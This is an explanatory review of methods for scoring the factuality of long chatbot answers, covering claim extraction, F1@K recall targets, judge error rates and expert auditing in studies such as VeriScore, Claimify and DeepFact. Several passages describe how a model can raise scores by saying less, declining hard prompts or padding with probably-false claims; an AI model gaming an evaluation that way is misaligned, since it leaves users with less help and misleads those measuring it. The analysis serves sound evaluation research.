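Changing the evidence source can affect a factuality score more than changing the model. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) took claims from biographies written by a small Llama model and used the same judge to check them against web search results and against the person's Wikipedia article. Web search supported 35 percent of the claims in an average biography, while Wikipedia supported 14 percent. FActScore, which uses Wikipedia, and SAFE, which uses web search, therefore measure different things, even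 when both scores are called precision.

SAFE's relevance check was meant to stop models from raising their scores with true statements unrelated to the question. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) applied SAFE's extraction steps to five texts. The check removed 11 percent of the 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant. One text answered a question about beautifully decorated castles by recommending Castello Maniace in Sicily, and the check removed the dates of its construction. Five texts are too few for a reliable error rate, but such mistakes affect scores. If the check removed claims 6 and 9 from the Hillary list because they are about Hunt and the Trust, precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.70, even though the reply hadn't changed.

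The extra steps were also slow. SAFE queries a language model twice for each claim, once to rewrite it and once to check its relevance. Song and colleagues needed 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another with GPT-4.

### VeriScore: only claims that evidence could settle

FActScore and SAFE try to turn everything in a text into claims. This works for biographies, but other answers contain advice, comparisons and opinions. In an example from Song and colleagues, a chatbot explains simply why beetroot is red and compares the pigment betacyanin to a superhero's cape. SAFE extracts "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape" as a fact. No search result is likely to support it, so the chatbot loses points for a figure of speech. In the Hillary reply, the sentence about the most inspiring climb would become a thirteenth, unsupported claim, and precision would drop to 9 ÷ 13 = 0.69.

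Song and colleagues' method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state that a reliable outside source could confirm. Each claim must include any details of time, place or relation that a reader needs to identify the event or state. Opinions, advice, hypothetical cases and personal experiences don't count. From the beetroot answer, VeriScore drops the part about the cape but keeps the false but checkable statement that betacyanins are a type of anthocyanin.

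VeriScore also extracts and rewrites claims in a single step. The extracting model processes the text one sentence at a time, with up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence as context. When the text answers a question, the model also receives the question. The three sentences before the last sentence about Hillary name only John Hunt, so the model needs the user's question to identify who died.

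Each claim then serves as its own search query, and the judge model receives the titles and short extracts of up to ten Google results. Song and colleagues distinguish supported, contradicted and inconclusive claims, but VeriScore counts the last two as unsupported. When people labelled 320 claims, they found 55 percent supported, 42 percent inconclusive and only 3 percent contradicted. A low VeriScore therefore mostly reflects a lack of evidence in the search results, and some of the inconclusive claims may well be true.

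To compare VeriScore's claim extraction with SAFE's, three raters looked at both methods' claim lists for 120 texts of eight kinds and chose the list that better covered the verifiable content. They preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgements. This is strong evidence that VeriScore leaves out unverifiable material, as its designers intended, but weaker evidence that it is better than SAFE as a whole. Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, and that check would have removed some of the worst claims, such as "3.2 is a number".

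The number of claims varied sensibly with the kind of text. GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books yielded 2.3 verifiable claims per sentence, while its short stories yielded 0.03. Claims outside biographies tended to be longer, averaging 12 words in a sample of everyday explanations compared with 7 in FActScore's biographies. Some claims can't be split without losing part of their meaning. For example, one response stated that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Checking separately that he won and that he had this reputation would not check whether one led to the other.

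Song and colleagues used VeriScore to compare 16 models. GPT-4o had the highest average score, 66.5 out of 100, and the best model with openly available weights, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 58.5. The ranking on biographies agreed only weakly with the ranking on ordinary chatbot conversations (0.39, where 1 means the same order), so a score from biographies alone is weak evidence of how a model compares with others in everyday use.

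### Why precision alone rewards saying little

A chatbot could answer the question about Hillary with "He was a beekeeper" and get a perfect precision of 1. Min and colleagues warned about this problem. In one of their examples, a biography of Mary I of England accurately describes her parents and her exclusion from the succession, but leaves out how she regained her place in it and became queen.

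In their results, two small models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both had a precision of about 40 percent, but Alpaca's biographies contained 17 facts on average and Vicuna's 46. A reader therefore got about 7 supported and 10 unsupported facts from an Alpaca biography, and about 18 supported and 28 unsupported facts from a Vicuna biography. Which model is better depends on what the reader wants, and precision alone can't distinguish the two.

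In a more extreme case, Amatya and colleagues tested a model that had learned in training to answer in a single short sentence. On biographies, it had the highest precision of six models, 37 percent, but averaged 0.4 supported claims per answer. The original model had a precision of 35 percent and averaged 12 supported claims per answer.

A model trained to maximise precision is likely to say less. In one test, *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) rewarded a model for factual accuracy alone. The share of accurate sentences rose from 24 to 47 percent, but the number of claims per answer fell from 21 to 15, and the answers covered less of the content on a checklist. With a reward for coverage alone, another model, Qwen3-4B, went from 24 claims per answer to 46, but its share of accurate sentences fell from 15 to 8 percent.

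### Recall at K and F1@K

SAFE's designers dealt with this by also counting how much a response contains. Recall normally means the share of all relevant items that someone has found, but nobody has a complete list of the facts that belong in an answer about Edmund Hillary. They used a target number K instead. If a response has T claims, of which S are supported, then

precision P = S ÷ T,

recall at K, or R = S ÷ K, with a maximum of 1,

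F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S = 0.

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is low if either one is low. VeriScore uses the same formula and averages the result over all responses to the same kind of prompt.

Nine of the 12 claims in the Hillary reply are supported, so its precision is 0.75. With K = 20, its recall is 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45 and its F1@20 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.45 ÷ 1.20 = 0.56. The one-line answer about the beekeeper has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.05, so its F1@20 is 0.10.

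The same reply gets very different scores when K changes:

| K | Precision | Recall at K | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 26 (VeriScore's value for biographies) | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 32 (VeriScore's value for LongFact) | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S ÷ (T + K). For the Hillary reply this is 18 ÷ 32, or 0.56 again. As with SimpleQA's F-score, an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. A chatbot with a score of 0.56 can therefore expect to gain by adding any claim that is more than 28 percent likely to be supported, even if it is probably false. Once a response has K supported claims, recall can't rise, so a new claim helps only if its chance of being supported is higher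 than the share of existing claims that are supported.

The formula also gives 0 to a chatbot that says it knows nothing about an obscure person, because its reply contains no supported claims. A chatbot that invents an entire biography gets the same score. FActScore leaves non-answers out of the average, but a model can then raise its score by declining hard prompts. Min and colleagues recommended publishing the share of declined prompts and the average number of facts along with the score.

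### Where the target comes from

The right number of facts in an answer depends on why someone is asking. A child who needs one sentence for a school poster and a journalist preparing an obituary might both type "Who was Edmund Hillary?", and nobody could tell from the question whether 3 facts or 100 would be enough.

Song and colleagues set K, the number of claims expected in a complete answer, to the median number that VeriScore extracted from all the tested models' responses to the same kind of prompt. K was 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies, 11 for chatbot conversations and 4 for FreshQA, a set of questions that mostly need short answers.

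On FreshQA, this gave GPT-4o a score of 58 and Claude 3 Haiku a score of 78, although GPT-4o was slightly more accurate. Song and colleagues themselves questioned this result. GPT-4o gave short, direct answers with an average of 3.4 claims, and 74.7 percent of its claims had support. Claude 3 Haiku added background information and averaged 5.5 claims, of which 72.7 percent had support. GPT-4o scored lower because its answers often had fewer than four supported claims. The effect of recall seems more reasonable on LongFact, where users presumably do want detail. GPT-3.5-turbo-1106, an older model, had the highest precision there (91 percent) but wrote only about 10 sentences per answer and scored 65. GPT-4o had a precision of 85 percent, wrote 26 sentences per answer and scored 87.

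A median also depends on which models a tester includes. Amatya and colleagues calculated K from several groups of models and applied each value to the same biographies. In a group of twelve that included five versions of the model with one-sentence answers, K was 5, and the original Llama model scored 0.44. K was 29 when it came from a single model scored alone, and the Llama model then scored 0.33 for the same text. The six models they compared kept the same order throughout. But one model's small lead over the original, the only gain in the comparison that looked substantial, was no longer statistically significant when K rose from 20 to 23 on biographies.

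Testers who set K to a median disagree about which claims to count. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes K as the median number of supported claims, which is a lower target than the median number of all claims whenever models make mistakes. Other testers choose a round number. One training method that Amatya and colleagues examined uses K = 100, although the models involved made only about 46 claims per response. Even if all 46 were true, the score could not exceed 0.63.

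Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) argued in *Beyond Precision* that no one can reliably infer the target number from how models behave, and that prompts often don't specify it. They replaced it with a list of actual facts. Their program retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them with VeriScore's method and merges duplicates. A judge model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic. Recall is the share of the selected facts that the response covers. GPT-4o mini covered 43 percent of the reference facts on LongFact and 9 percent on biographies.

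This method handles the missing facts in the biography of Mary I better, since a response can no longer make up for an important omission with trivia. It is still somewhat arbitrary, because someone has to decide how many documents to retrieve and how important a fact must be to get on the list. The lists that Jafari and colleagues used were also short, averaging 7 facts for LongFact and 11 for biographies. In addition, a true claim counts as unsupported if it isn't in the retrieved documents.

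*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues against flat lists of facts altogether, because they can't represent how the parts of an answer fit together. For example, a recipe could contain every correct step in the wrong order, and a program that checked each step separately would give it full marks.

### Which methods testers still use

Researchers still used all three methods in 2026, usually with newer language models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) ran FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore side by side with GPT-5.4. *Only Say What You Know* used VeriScore with GPT-5 as its main measure. Researchers also still use FActScore's biography prompts and LongFact without the original programs. *From Refuse to Richness* used both to check its models during training.

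Testers often combine parts of different methods. *IUQ* (2026), for example, took 50 LongFact prompts whose subjects have Wikipedia articles. It checked the answers against those articles, as FActScore does, because web search would have made the results harder to reproduce. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is a version of FActScore that anyone can run with open models.

Most of the newer methods try to cut time and cost. Song and colleagues calculated that scoring 400 of GPT-4o's responses with commercial models would cost $1,038, so they trained smaller open models to extract and judge the claims. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two successors. VeriFastScore collects the evidence first, then uses one small model to extract and judge all the claims in roughly a single pass. FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when its judge model is very confident about a claim.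 This saves many searches, but the judge then relies on what it learned in training instead of on evidence, and it can be confident about the same popular misconceptions as the model it is judging.

Because of these variations, two scores with the same name may not be comparable. Amatya and colleagues found that a version of LongFact regenerated in 2026 shifted the scores of an unchanged model by about 19 points. When they ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it produced different lists of claims for more than half of them.

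## Do the extracted claims say what the text said?

Extracted claims usually follow from the text, but they can leave out context that matters to the verdict. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compared four extraction methods. With the two best, 99 percent of claims followed from the text. But with all four, restoring the missing context changed the verdict on roughly one claim in eight.

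A judge model normally sees only the extracted claims. If extraction changes the meaning, the score applies to a slightly different text from the one the chatbot wrote.

### How claims change meaning

Microsoft's *Claimify*, a blog post about the same research, describes a typical case in which a simple instruction to extract claims from a chatbot's overview of emerging markets produced 30 claims. They looked reasonable, but several had lost part of their meaning. The table below combines examples from the post with one from *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) and an invented one about George Mallory and Andrew Irvine, who disappeared on Everest in 1924. Some wording is shortened.

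| What goes wrong | Text | Extracted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lost qualifier | The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers when members broke their obligations | The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers |
| Unresolved pronoun | Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and won the Nobel Prize in 1921 | He won the Nobel Prize in 1921 |
| Severed cause | Inflation has made Argentina's currency plunge | Argentina's currency has plunged |
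| Hedge turned into an assertion | Mallory and Irvine may have reached the summit | Mallory and Irvine reached the summit |
| Reported finding turned into a fact | The U.N. found that contaminated water made many people in Derna ill | Contaminated water made many people in Derna ill |
| Joint statement divided | Cars and trucks together emit the most greenhouse gas in transport | Cars emit the most greenhouse gas in transport |

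These changes can raise or lower a score. A judge would probably reject the claim about the World Trade Organization, even though the original sentence is true, because there is plenty of evidence that the organization works to reduce trade barriers. The claim about Argentina's currency would pass without anyone checking whether inflation was the cause. In the Derna example, the chatbot could be right about what the U.N. found even if the U.N. was wrong, but the judge would look for evidence about the water instead of about the report.

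The extracting model can also hide a chatbot's mistakes. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, warned that the model might rewrite a false claim as a true one. For example, the earlier reply called Edmund Hillary "a beekeeper from Australia". A model that has learned his nationality might extract "Hillary was from New Zealand" instead. The chatbot would then get credit for a fact it got wrong.

Measures that score the whole list of claims together can miss such faults. Tran and colleagues count how many of a sentence's names, dates and numbers appear somewhere in the list. The Einstein sentence gets a full score because his name is in the first claim, even though the second claim begins with "He". A separate check has to find the pronoun before the program can replace it. Tran and colleagues also showed that asking a language model to repair its own claims can make them worse, since it may create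 new compound claims while fixing others.

### Small claims need their context back

The smaller a claim is, the more context it needs to stand alone, and the added context gives the judge more to check.

Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, illustrate this with a biography of Quentin Tarantino that calls him one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema, decades before he was born. There are three ways to process this sentence:

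| Order of steps | Resulting claims | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | He was a director; he worked in 1930s cinema; he was highly influential in directing | 2 of 3 |
| Split, then add context | The same three claims, each now about Tarantino in the 1930s | 0 of 3 |
| Add context, then split | The first three claims with his name added, plus "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker" | 3 of 4 |

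The third method can also credit the chatbot repeatedly for the same fact, for example when a program adds "an American filmmaker" to every sentence before splitting it.

Gunjal and Durrett's *Molecular Facts* (2024) proposed, as a compromise, that a claim should stand alone but contain as little added information as possible. Their method asks a language model to list what is ambiguous in a claim, such as a name that several people share, then rewrite the claim to resolve the ambiguities. Metropolitansky and Larson objected that this forces the model to choose an interpretation even when the text doesn't show which one is right. The model also relies on what it learned in training instead of on the text, so it can add errors.

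Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze tested how much added context affects scores, using the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 language models. When they only split the text into claims, 33 percent of the claims had support on average. Also rewriting the claims with the Molecular Facts method raised the average to 46 percent, with the same biographies and judge model.

Missing names explain a good part of such increases. In a similar comparison with the researchers' own splitter, DnD, about 16 percent of claims went from unsupported to supported when context was added. Nearly half of these had contained a pronoun. For example, the judge rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the same claim about Susan Sarandon. The judge's instructions already named the subject of the biography, so a stronger model than this small 2023 one might not have needed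 the name again. About 3 percent of claims changed the other way. For example, the judge accepted a claim that "the sitcom" had featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor, but rejected the rewritten version that named the sitcom.

DnDScore gives the judge both the short claim and its longer rewrite. The judge decides whether the short claim is true and uses the long one only to understand it. In one example, the long version of a claim about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera wrongly gave him another wrestler's real name. The judge rejected the long version on its own, but when it had both, it accepted the short claim that he had begun a wrestling career.

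Added context can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Another rewritten claim wrongly describes Prince Daniel of Sweden, Prince Carl Philip's brother-in-law, as his sibling. The judge accepted it, and Wanner and colleagues list it as a case in which context helped.

The same biographies scored between 33 and 62 percent, depending on which combination the researchers used. They supported the higher scores with examples rather than a comparison with human verdicts, so it's unclear which score is most accurate.

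### Claimify: decide what the sentence means first

Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, deals with ambiguity before it splits anything. It takes a question and an answer, and works in four stages:

1. A program divides the answer into sentences and stores the neighbouring sentences as context.
2. A language model looks for verifiable content in each sentence. It drops sentences that have none and rewrites mixed ones to keep only the verifiable part.
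3. The model looks for words that could refer to several things and for grammar that allows several readings. It asks whether a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning, given the question and the context. If so, it rewrites the sentence to make that meaning clear. If not, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it.
4. The model splits the remaining sentences into claims that stand alone. It puts information that it inferred from the context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

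Claimify's third stage distinguishes it from earlier methods. In the overview of emerging markets, the full sentence about Derna ended with "highlighting the need for improved water management". Readers could disagree about whether the U.N. drew that conclusion or the chatbot added it, so Claimify extracted nothing from the sentence. As a result, nobody checked the clear part, which said that the U.N. had linked the water to illness.

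Such refusals affected only 2.4 to 5.4 percent of sentences, depending on the language model that ran the method. But if chatbots make more mistakes in ambiguous sentences than in clear ones, leaving out the ambiguous ones would make chatbots look slightly more truthful than they are.

Claimify's output still has some of the problems it is meant to solve. The chatbot's overview stated that Afghanistan and Sudan had faced challenges similar to Libya's. From this, Claimify extracted the claim that Afghanistan had experienced challenges related to contaminated water, which may not be what the statement meant. Claimify also reduced the "pivotal role" of climate change in food insecurity to "a role".

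### Measuring what extraction leaves out

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify and competing methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web. They ran every method with GPT-4o and checked three things.

The first criterion was whether each claim follows from the text. The second, coverage, was whether the claims include the verifiable details and leave out the rest. For example, "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" contains two verifiable details and one opinion. A method that extracts "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" correctly identifies that the sentence contains facts, but it keeps the opinion and loses both numbers.

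The third was whether a claim has enough context. People often disagree about this, so Metropolitansky and Larson looked at whether adding context changes the verdict. Suppose a text reports that John Smith defended government regulations in a podcast about electric cars, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A language model writes a second version with as much context as possible, including the podcast and its topic. A program then searches for evidence on both versions and compares the verdicts. If Smith opposes regulation in healthcare, the short version might fail while the long one passes, which shows that the missing context mattered. A claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency needs no more context, because "the court" can only mean one court there.

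| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details included | Unverifiable details left out | Claims that pass the context test (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

Claimify's main advantage is coverage. VeriScore left out nearly all the unverifiable details, but it also missed 44 percent of the verifiable ones. SAFE and DnD kept most of the details but also most of the opinions. They had no instructions for sentences without facts, and correctly identified whether a sentence contained facts only 64 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for assuming that every sentence did.

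Part of the gap may come from VeriScore's narrower definition of a verifiable claim. Metropolitansky and Larson also used a language model to label which details were verifiable and whether the claims included them. They checked its labels for 80 sentences and agreed with 97 percent of those on whether the claims included a detail.

Claimify led by only about two points on the context test. With Bing instead of Google, its lead over VeriScore was too small to rule out chance. Removing the ambiguity stage, which makes Claimify distinctive, made coverage worse but had no significant effect on the context test, so that stage doesn't explain the small lead.

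With every method, the short and long versions of a claim got different verdicts in 11.5 to 13.5 percent of cases. In 6.5 to 8.2 percent of cases, the short version passed and the long one failed, and in 4.4 to 5.9 percent the reverse happened. These errors partly cancel out in an average score, but they still matter to someone who wants to know which statements in an answer are wrong. Missing context may not explain all of them, because a longer claim needs more evidence and a search can fail to find it.

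In another 7 to 10 percent of cases, both versions passed but the evidence for the short one didn't support the long one. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence describing Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A checker could confirm "Miller has been described as an architect" with a page about a John Miller who designs buildings.

Missing dates remain a problem too. Claimify would probably accept "The unemployment rate decreased in California" because no word in it has two meanings, but nobody can check the sentence without knowing the period. Metropolitansky and Larson chose not to reject all such sentences, because many texts contain no dates.

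### Does splitting help at all?

Extracted claims can go wrong in many ways. The evidence suggests that splitting sentences into claims is still better than judging them whole, up to a point, but that very small claims can do more harm than good.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group as DnDScore, compared different splitters on Min and colleagues' biographies. Depending on the splitter, the average score ranged from 24.1 to 35.3 percent, and the number of claims per biography from 20 to 44.

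Most of that range comes from one splitter, which cuts sentences according to their grammar and then has a language model clean up the pieces. It produced claims such as "Rights are civil" and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and only 86 percent of its claims matched the original sentence. The other splitters gave average scores between 33.0 and 35.3 percent. The splitters that produced the fewest and the most claims both averaged 33.0 percent, so doubling the number of claims doesn't necessarily change the score.

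The choice of splitter could still affect close rankings. Alpaca 65B beat InstructGPT 44.0 to 40.1 with the splitter that produced the most claims, but lost 42.8 to 43.2 with the one that produced the fewest. Wanner and colleagues recommended discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support, so that a chatbot isn't penalised for claims the splitter added. This raised average scores by 2.5 to 4.2 points.

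They also preferred splitters that produce many small claims supported by the text, because this makes errors easier to locate. Their own splitter learned from examples in which each claim gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things, an idea they took from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Huang pointed out that a splitter could raise its count of supported claims by paraphrasing the same fact repeatedly. Metropolitansky and Larson argued that there is no natural place to stop splitting. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits sensibly into two claims, but a splitter could also extract "California exists".

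*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) examined whether splitting a text into claims makes fact-checking more accurate. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze summarise its finding as a trade-off between accuracy and noise. A comparison in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a moderate number of claims works best. It measured how well the final verdicts matched human labels in six settings, using macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported texts.

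| Splitter | Average number of claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp, which decides when a text needs splitting | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| VeriScore's instructions | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| FActScore's instructions | 22.9 | 65.5 |

Too many claims can hurt partly because, in four of the six settings, a text counted as supported only if every claim passed. If a judge wrongly rejects 2 percent of true claims, independently of each other, an entirely true text has an 85 percent chance of passing with 8 claims but only a 63 percent chance with 23.

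But the table doesn't isolate the effect of claim size, because DyDecomp ran on different language models, and Magomere and colleagues trained their splitter to produce claims that suited the judge. They also instruct it to identify causal links, attributions and negations before splitting and to keep them in the claims. Like Claimify, it can reject a sentence that it can't make clear.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) found that likely errors were easier to spot among claims than among sentences. It compared methods that don't look anything up, mostly ones that involve asking a model the same question several times and seeing which statements recur. The best method for claims ranked a random true claim above a random false one 67 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the model and the topic. For sentences,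 the figure was 57 to 72 percent, and it was lower than the figure for claims in all ten comparisons. Two judge models also agreed more often on claims (89 to 92 percent) than on sentences (82 to 85 percent).

The exception was methods that turn each statement into a question and check whether the model answers it the same way every time. These mostly worked better with full sentences than with extracted claims. The claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", and a model can correctly answer "comedian" one time and "writer" the next. The full sentence lists all her professions, so the question about it has one complete answer.

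### Why biographies and science entries are the easy case

Bouchard and colleagues also provide some of the most favourable evidence about extraction. Two of them checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 responses. Only one misstated the response, so 99.8 percent were faithful. Another 13 (3.2 percent) made no sense without the surrounding text, and three claims in the responses had not been extracted.

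These responses were unusually easy to split into claims. They were biographies and short entries about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, and the instructions for the science and geography entries asked for facts. Each response had one main subject, so it was usually clear what "he" or "it" referred to, and there were probably few hedges, disputed causes or reports of other people's opinions. For the science and geography entries, the researchers had also chosen the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles. A language model has a lot of information about such subjects, which makes it easier to fill in a missing name correctly.

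The audit also had a narrower purpose than Metropolitansky and Larson's context test. The claim "The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers" is faithful to its source and makes sense on its own, so it could pass an audit like this one and still get the wrong verdict.

Answers that reason their way to a conclusion are harder to split into claims. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied answers to questions about videos with sound, in which the model has to cite the moments that support its statements. Their method discards sentences that only draw a conclusion, such as "Therefore, the statement is incorrect", because no moment in the video shows the conclusion. The best model they tried for this step was 84 percent accurate against human labels, averaged over sentences to keep and sentences to discard.

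Splitting can also obscure which citation supports which fact. Suppose a sentence contains two facts and correctly cites one moment in the video for each. Wan and colleagues' method attaches both citations to both facts, which makes four pairs, only two of which are relevant. Citation precision is then 50 percent, although the model cited everything correctly.

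## How is a claim judged true or false, and how often is the judge wrong?

A checker searches for evidence, compares it with the claim and chooses a label. The error rate depends heavily on the kind of claim. SAFE, which checks claims with Google, did well on biographies in 2024, but it was right about only 56 percent of the sentences in a 2026 test on research reports. In the same test, human specialists checking reports in their own fields were right about only 61 percent of a set of hidden test sentences.

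### From evidence to a label

A search engine returns a list of pages with a short extract, or snippet, from each. Some judge models see only the snippets, while others also open the pages. A judge checking the claim that Edmund Hillary died in Wellington should label it "contradicted" if an obituary gives Auckland as the place of death. If the pages mention only the year of his death, the judge should label the claim "inconclusive".

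Sources can also disagree. *DeepFact*, which tests how well people and programs check long research reports, counts a sentence as supported only if at least one source backs every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. Someone still has to decide how credible each source is, and even professional fact-checkers don't always reach the same verdict.

A claim supported by a source can still be false if the source is wrong. One AI-written report in DeepFact included the claim that some researchers had proposed training special models to grade long texts. The automatic judge labelled this claim supported because it found a paper that described an earlier study this way. A human checker looked up the earlier study and found that it had only used existing language models as graders. The judge had correctly matched the claim to the paper, but the paper had misreported the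 study.

Evidence can also go out of date. SciFact, an older collection of labelled scientific claims, includes the claim that ADHD drugs do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. SciFact labels the claim true, and the study supplied with it supports that label. DeepFact cites newer studies with longer follow-up, which report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

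A judge can also make the opposite error and reject a true claim because it finds no support for it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from particle physics, a claim that hypothetical particles called leptoquarks could contribute to a rare kind of decay. The claim cited a long review article, but SAFE used only snippets, which mentioned leptoquarks but not the decay, and rejected the claim. A judge that retrieved the full text found the relevant passage and accepted the claim. Snippets are least useful for details in tables, footnotes or the middle of a long document, which are often the details that most need checking.

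### SAFE and the human annotators

The best-known early evidence that a language model could replace human checkers came from SAFE's own designers. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues ran it on about 16,000 facts that people had labelled in the FActScore biographies. SAFE's labels matched the human annotators' on 72 percent of the facts. The researchers then reviewed a random 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE right in 76, the annotators right in 19, and both wrong in five. SAFE was also about 20 times cheaper than the annotators.

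If SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE judged about 93 percent of the facts correctly (72 + 0.76 × 28) and the annotators about 77 percent. These are upper limits because the researchers re-examined only disagreements, so a false claim that both SAFE and an annotator accepted was counted as a correct judgment.

The annotators also had to judge each fact against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, and the researchers used Google to settle the disagreements. An annotator who correctly found nothing in Wikipedia about an actor's early career could therefore be marked wrong because SAFE had found it on another site. The 76 to 19 result partly measures the advantage of having more sources. Choosing a different source can even change which model scores higher. All the facts came from biographies, so the comparison couldn't show how SAFE would do on harder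 material.

### Specialists and planted errors

To measure how often checkers are wrong, a researcher needs claims whose labels are already certain. DeepFact created such claims and hid them among ordinary ones.

The checkers were PhD students who had published in the field they were checking, such as public health, education or environmental engineering. Each student wrote research questions, AI systems answered them with long reports, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies five students. This is a small group, although the whole project took more than 400 hours of expert time.

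The researchers already knew the labels of 143 of the 621 sentences in the test set. They had chosen 23 of these because they were true, narrow and easy to confirm from a citation. They made each of the other 120 by putting an error into a real sentence from a report. In one, they swapped the findings of two studies. In another, they changed one antibiotic-resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a third, they changed determination from one of the factors behind language learners' listening scores to the primary factor.

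The students knew there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay. Working alone, they judged 87 of the 143 sentences correctly, or 60.8 percent. When the researchers later showed them the hidden sentences and explained how the sentences were made, the students confirmed 99.3 percent of the labels, so the low score isn't due to wrong labels.

The students' score mainly reflects planted errors that they missed, so it doesn't measure their error rate on ordinary sentences. Most of the hidden sentences were false, and a student who rejected all of them would have scored 84 percent. The students misjudged 56 sentences, at most 23 of which were true, so they missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors. Even the lower number is more than a quarter of the planted errors, in reports the students had picked as the ones they could check best.

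Asking a second specialist wouldn't necessarily help. In a trial run, a student of one kind of language-model research was slower and less accurate at checking a report on another kind. Second checkers with slightly different expertise often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

### Letting a model challenge the label

The researchers proposed a procedure called Audit-then-Score, in which nobody treats the experts' first labels as final:

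1. A model, the challenger, checks every sentence and gives a verdict with its reasons.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its evidence.
3. An expert compares the two arguments and keeps or changes the label.
4. The researchers score the challenger against the revised labels.

The students did this three times, with a stronger challenger each time. They did not know how good each challenger was, and the researchers had told them that both the models' verdicts and the students' own earlier verdicts contained errors.

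| Round | Challenger | Hidden sentences with the right label | Sentences needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

Over the four rounds, wrong labels on the hidden sentences fell from 56 to 13. The three audit rounds together took about half as much expert time as the first round of labelling. Auditing fewer disagreements would have saved more time. When the researchers replayed the rounds with a random three-quarters of the disagreements, the final accuracy was 89.5 percent.

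The design can't show how much of the improvement came from the models' arguments, because students also reread the same sentences repeatedly, and some might have found more errors on a second reading without help. A comparison with a control group that rechecked its own labels without seeing a model's verdict would have separated the two effects.

### Do experts adopt the model's mistakes?

A persuasive model could talk an expert out of a correct answer. If this happened often, the labels would drift towards whatever models believe, and later models would get high scores for sharing the same errors. The DeepFact researchers reported how verdicts on the hidden sentences changed after the students saw a model's reasoning. Their percentages match the first audit round, and convert to these counts:

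| Before the audit | Sentences | Student right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Student and model both right | 64 | 64 |
| Student wrong, model right | 40 | 32 |
| Student right, model wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Student and model both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The model was wrong about 39 sentences. The students made 16 of the same errors before they saw its arguments and 20 afterwards. In this round, the model's arguments misled the students four times and corrected them 32 times.

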